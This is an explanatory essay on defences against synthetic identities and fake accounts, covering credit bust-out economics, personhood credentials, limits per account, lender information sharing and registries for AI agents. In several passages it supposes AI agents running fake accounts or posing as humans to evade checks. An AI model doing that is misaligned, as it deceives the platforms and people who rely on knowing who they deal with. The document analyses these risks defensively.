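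The check has other gaps. The Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) points out that phone companies and medical providers can't use it, and that lenders can't run it on their existing accounts, so a sleeper that opened its accounts before 2020 can keep them. The check also doesn't show that applicants are who they say they are. Industry experts expected fraudsters to move to ordinary identity theft, in which all three details are real. Data breaches supply such details, and those in 2018 alone exposed more than 446 million records.

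GAO found that the agency had set no goals for the service's benefits and wasn't measuring them. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from SentiLink, which reported synthetic identities in 0.3% to 0.6% of new accounts in 2020 and, more recently, in 0.5% to 0.9% of applications. These figures show no decline, but the comparison is poor because the earlier estimate came from smaller lenders and counted accounts instead of applications. Fraud might also have grown faster without the service.

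Meeting applicants in person requires a real person to appear for each identity, but it doesn't reliably expose a false name. ID Analytics found that only half of synthetic identities applied through digital channels, and the Federal Reserve inferred that a significant number of fraudsters pass KYC checks face to face. In-person checks do limit the number of fake identities, because AI agents can't attend them. If each visit takes an hour, 7,000 invented borrowers require 7,000 hours of human time, and staff may notice the same few faces.

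### Proving that an account belongs to a person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) analyses a digital credential that would show a website that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. The issuer must give each person at most one credential and have ways to limit transfer and theft, according to The Decoder's *Humans might need a permission slip to use the internet soon*. In MIT's *3 Questions*, two of the researchers explain that applicants would have to appear in person or have an existing tie to the government, such as a tax number. An AI system can't go to a government office, and the researchers say that even the most sophisticated one can't fake the cryptography.

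The idea closely resembles the once-in-a-lifetime identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed in 2001. One difference is that the one-per-person limit applies to each issuer separately. If a website accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to open five accounts, but that would hardly help an operator who wants thousands.

A more serious weakness is that the holder may willingly let an agent use the credential. Americans have taken money to keep North Korean workers' laptops in their homes, and the New Jersey ring paid consumers to add strangers to their credit cards. The "proof of humanity" check before the Linea airdrop apparently didn't keep operators out, though it may have been weaker than the credentials Adler and colleagues have in mind.

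The effect of credential rental depends on how much a fake identity can earn. If people rent out their personhood credentials for $50 a month, the expected profit from the earlier fake borrower, at a 3% closure rate and with $10 upkeep, falls from $4,690 to about $3,580. The scheme is still profitable. For a forum account, a rent of only $5 a month raises the break-even payoff from $36 to about $370. But if one credential works on ten forums, the rent is 50 cents per account and the break-even payoff is about $70. Personhood credentials would therefore give the most protection to forums and other systems with small payoffs, provided that operators couldn't spread the rent over many sites.

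Credentials could also make a ban last. If a site can recognise a banned holder's credential, that person can't open another account with it, and the operator has to recruit somebody new. People who lend out their credentials would risk losing access themselves. But someone whose credential was stolen might face the same ban, so the issuer needs a way to cancel and replace credentials without letting people use replacements to escape bans.

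The issuer also has to keep a register of who has already received a credential. This register can leak, even if websites never learn a holder's name. If it contains fingerprints or face scans, people can't replace them as they would a password. Using several issuers reduces the damage from any one leak but lets each person hold more credentials.

### Limiting what a trusted identity can take

A defender who can't tell which identities are false can still limit what each of them can do. From July 2026, Ofcom required mobile networks to limit the volume of messages from pay-as-you-go SIM cards, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. The limit applies to every such card. Most people never send enough messages to notice, but a scammer needs more cards to reach the same number of victims. The limit also makes the ban on SIM farms more useful,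 because it is hard to run hundreds of cards without a SIM farm.

Lenders already raise credit limits gradually. The cultivation condition shows how slowly limits would have to rise to make a bust-out unprofitable. This table assumes, as before, that a fake borrower costs $100 to set up and $10 a month to maintain.

| Age of the account | Highest unprofitable limit at a 3% closure rate | Highest unprofitable limit at a 10% closure rate |
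|---|---|---|
| New | $100 | $100 |
| One year | $290 | $610 |
| Two years | $570 | $2,400 |
| Three years | $960 | $8,800 |

At a 3% closure rate, a customer with three years of good history could borrow less than $1,000, which few lenders or customers would accept. With better detection, the lender can safely offer an honest customer about nine times as much. The limit must also apply to all of a borrower's accounts combined, because if five lenders each offer Sam $960, a bust-out yields $4,800. Real lenders don't need to make every fraud unprofitable, since interest from honest customers covers some losses. Even so, the table shows why low limits alone can't protect consumer credit.

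A deposit limits the lender's loss more directly. With a secured credit card, for example, a customer who deposits $300 can borrow up to $300. But the Federal Reserve lists secured credit among the ways synthetic identities build a record. Although the deposit protects the first lender, the repayments help the borrower get credit from the next one without a deposit. Deposits also exclude people who have no savings.

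Marketplaces can delay paying the seller until the buyer has had time to complain. If a seller takes $3,000 a month and the marketplace holds each payment for 14 days, about $1,400 is held at any time. At an interest rate of 1.5% a month, that costs an honest seller about $21 a month. A seller who ships nothing loses the held payments if the first complaints arrive within two weeks. The delay doesn't help buyers who discover the fraud later, and AgentValve's complaint deadline has the same problem.

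Software projects can review each change regardless of who proposed it. Review stopped the malware in the AISI incident, but it has to cover everything that users receive. To catch the XZ Utils backdoor, a second person would have had to compare the release packages with the public code. Review takes time that volunteers may not have. If a project receives 100 changes a month and each review takes 20 minutes, a second reviewer adds about 33 hours of work a month. Review can't protect a lender, because the lender can't tell from the loan itself whether the borrower intends to repay it.

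### Telling other institutions

Lenders can raise the closure rate by sharing what they discover. If a bank records a bust-out as fraud rather than ordinary bad debt, it can look for other accounts with the same number or address. Other banks can run the same search only if they hear about the fraud.

Suppose Sam has accounts with five lenders, and each lender independently has a 1% chance of recognising him each month. If the lenders don't share what they find, each account has a 70% chance of lasting three years. If one lender's discovery closes all five accounts, each account's chance falls to 16%, even though no lender has become better at detection.

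Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If each of five lenders has a 0.1% chance a month of wrongly flagging an honest customer, and they don't share warnings, the customer has about a 3.5% chance of losing any given account within three years. If they share warnings and all close the account after any one flag, the customer has about a 16% chance of losing all five. A shared warning should therefore prompt each lender to review the customer again, and customers need a way to see and challenge it.

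American law lets financial institutions share some customer information to investigate money laundering and related crimes. But the Federal Reserve reported in 2020 that some institutions were unsure which information they could share under the law's protection. They also worried about privacy, their reputations and losing an advantage over competitors. At least one service provider was already comparing accounts across hundreds of institutions. Small lenders have the most to gain from such services, since they see too few cases to recognise patterns themselves. Experts suggested a central service that could confirm a fact, such as a customer's age, without handing over the underlying data.

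Fraudsters can abuse the rules that protect people from bad data. Credit washing works partly because a lender has only four days to respond when a borrower disputes a debt as identity theft. If the lender misses the deadline, the credit bureau must delete the record. The Federal Reserve's experts feared that fraudsters would also use state privacy laws to delete information about the people they invent.

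Sharing information can lead police to the operators themselves. In a recent British case, the mobile company VodafoneThree identified suspected SIM farms and reported them to police and the National Crime Agency. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports that the investigation led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. The suspects were allegedly sending scam messages, so the case doesn't show how many long-lived fake accounts such cooperation would expose.

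### Making somebody answer for an agent

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that personhood credentials don't carry over to AI agents because an agent has no body and copying it takes almost no effort. It suggests alternatives such as a statement from the operator or money that the operator locks up. It adds that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry that others could use to trace an agent to its owners, much as a bank checks a state register before lending to a company. The registry doesn't exist yet, but some of its parts do. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a company called Indicio issues credentials that agents can use to prove what they are authorised to do. None of the credentials the paper surveys can show whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated.

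Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, combine several checks. Each agent receives a time-limited delegation that ties its actions to a human. Fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour are meant to reveal the kind of model swap that Hu and colleagues warned about. But people still log in through existing services. If someone can get a login for a fake person, the agent's actions will be traced to somebody who doesn't exist. A shell company would cause the same problem, and the New Jersey ring set up about 80 of them.

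Registration is likely to be easiest to adopt where companies already know each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes environments in which organisations have agreed on common rules from open ones with no central authority. In the first kind, a company can refuse to deal with unregistered agents and sue the owner of an agent that cheats, but nobody can require every agent on the open internet to register.

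Registration is even less effective against agents posing as humans. An agent running a fake forum account has no reason to present an agent's credential. To catch it, the forum would have to require proof that every account either belongs to a person or has a named person responsible for it, which would subject human users to identity checks too.

### Who loses when strangers have to prove more

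Defences that treat a short record as suspicious can flag recent immigrants as well as synthetic borrowers. To reduce this harm, the Federal Reserve recommends combining several warning signs. That helps only if the signs are independent, but an immigrant's new email address, new phone number and short credit file all result from the recent move.

One sign on the Federal Reserve's list is a Social Security number issued after 2011. Most adults with such numbers are probably immigrants now. From about 2029, nearly every American who turns 18 will have one, so a lender that still relied on this sign would treat nearly all new adults as suspicious.

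Anchors could help some of these people. A nurse who arrived last month can match the government's register as soon as she has a number, instead of waiting three years to build a three-year record. But the match shows only that somebody with those details exists, not whether she pays her debts. A long record is evidence of both, so an anchor can replace it only as evidence that the person exists. The lender must still start with a small loan or find other evidence, such as rent payments or a record from her previous country.

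People who lack documents or can't travel to an office may lose access to websites that require personhood credentials. Adler's co-author Nouran Soliman says in MIT's interview that service providers could let people choose whether to use one. People may have little real choice, though, if sites hide posts by people without credentials or limit them more strictly. A strict limit on accounts would also make things harder for honest people who need more than one, for example to keep a support group separate from their work.

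### Prove the person or limit the account?

Supporters of personhood credentials and supporters of limits on each identity disagree about which problem to solve. Those who favor credentials want to stop one operator from posing as many people. Otherwise, an operator can get around a limit on each identity by adding more identities. Soliman also argues that people who want to deal only with verified humans currently have no reasonable way to do so.

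The second group would prefer limits that don't depend on knowing who anyone is. Such limits need no register of bodies or names, and nobody has to trust an issuer that could leak its records or refuse a credential to a political opponent. They also work against real people who cheat, including those who rent out their credentials. AgentValve shows that a limit can cover a whole group of false identities, but only where payments and trust run through a network the system can measure.

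Much of the disagreement depends on how cheaply people would rent out their credentials and how tightly a system can limit everyone before honest users leave. Nobody has good figures for either. The better choice also depends on whether the harm comes from one large act or many small ones. Many fake participants can distort a vote, a petition or a set of product ratings even if each does only what an honest participant may do. A lower limit per account doesn't help there, but some proof that the participants are separate people probably does.

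A credential proving that someone is human is less useful for software releases, because one contributor can do enormous damage and a government that wants access can find a real person to play the part. Jia Tan was probably human, and a credential would only have confirmed that. Having someone else check each release is a better defence.

Consumer credit needs both approaches, because fraudsters can open thousands of accounts and take a large sum from each. Lenders can combine a register match with limits that rise gradually and shared warnings, and they have staff to deal with people who wrongly fail a check. A volunteer forum has no such staff. If spam is its main problem, it can limit how much new members post instead of asking anyone to prove their identity.
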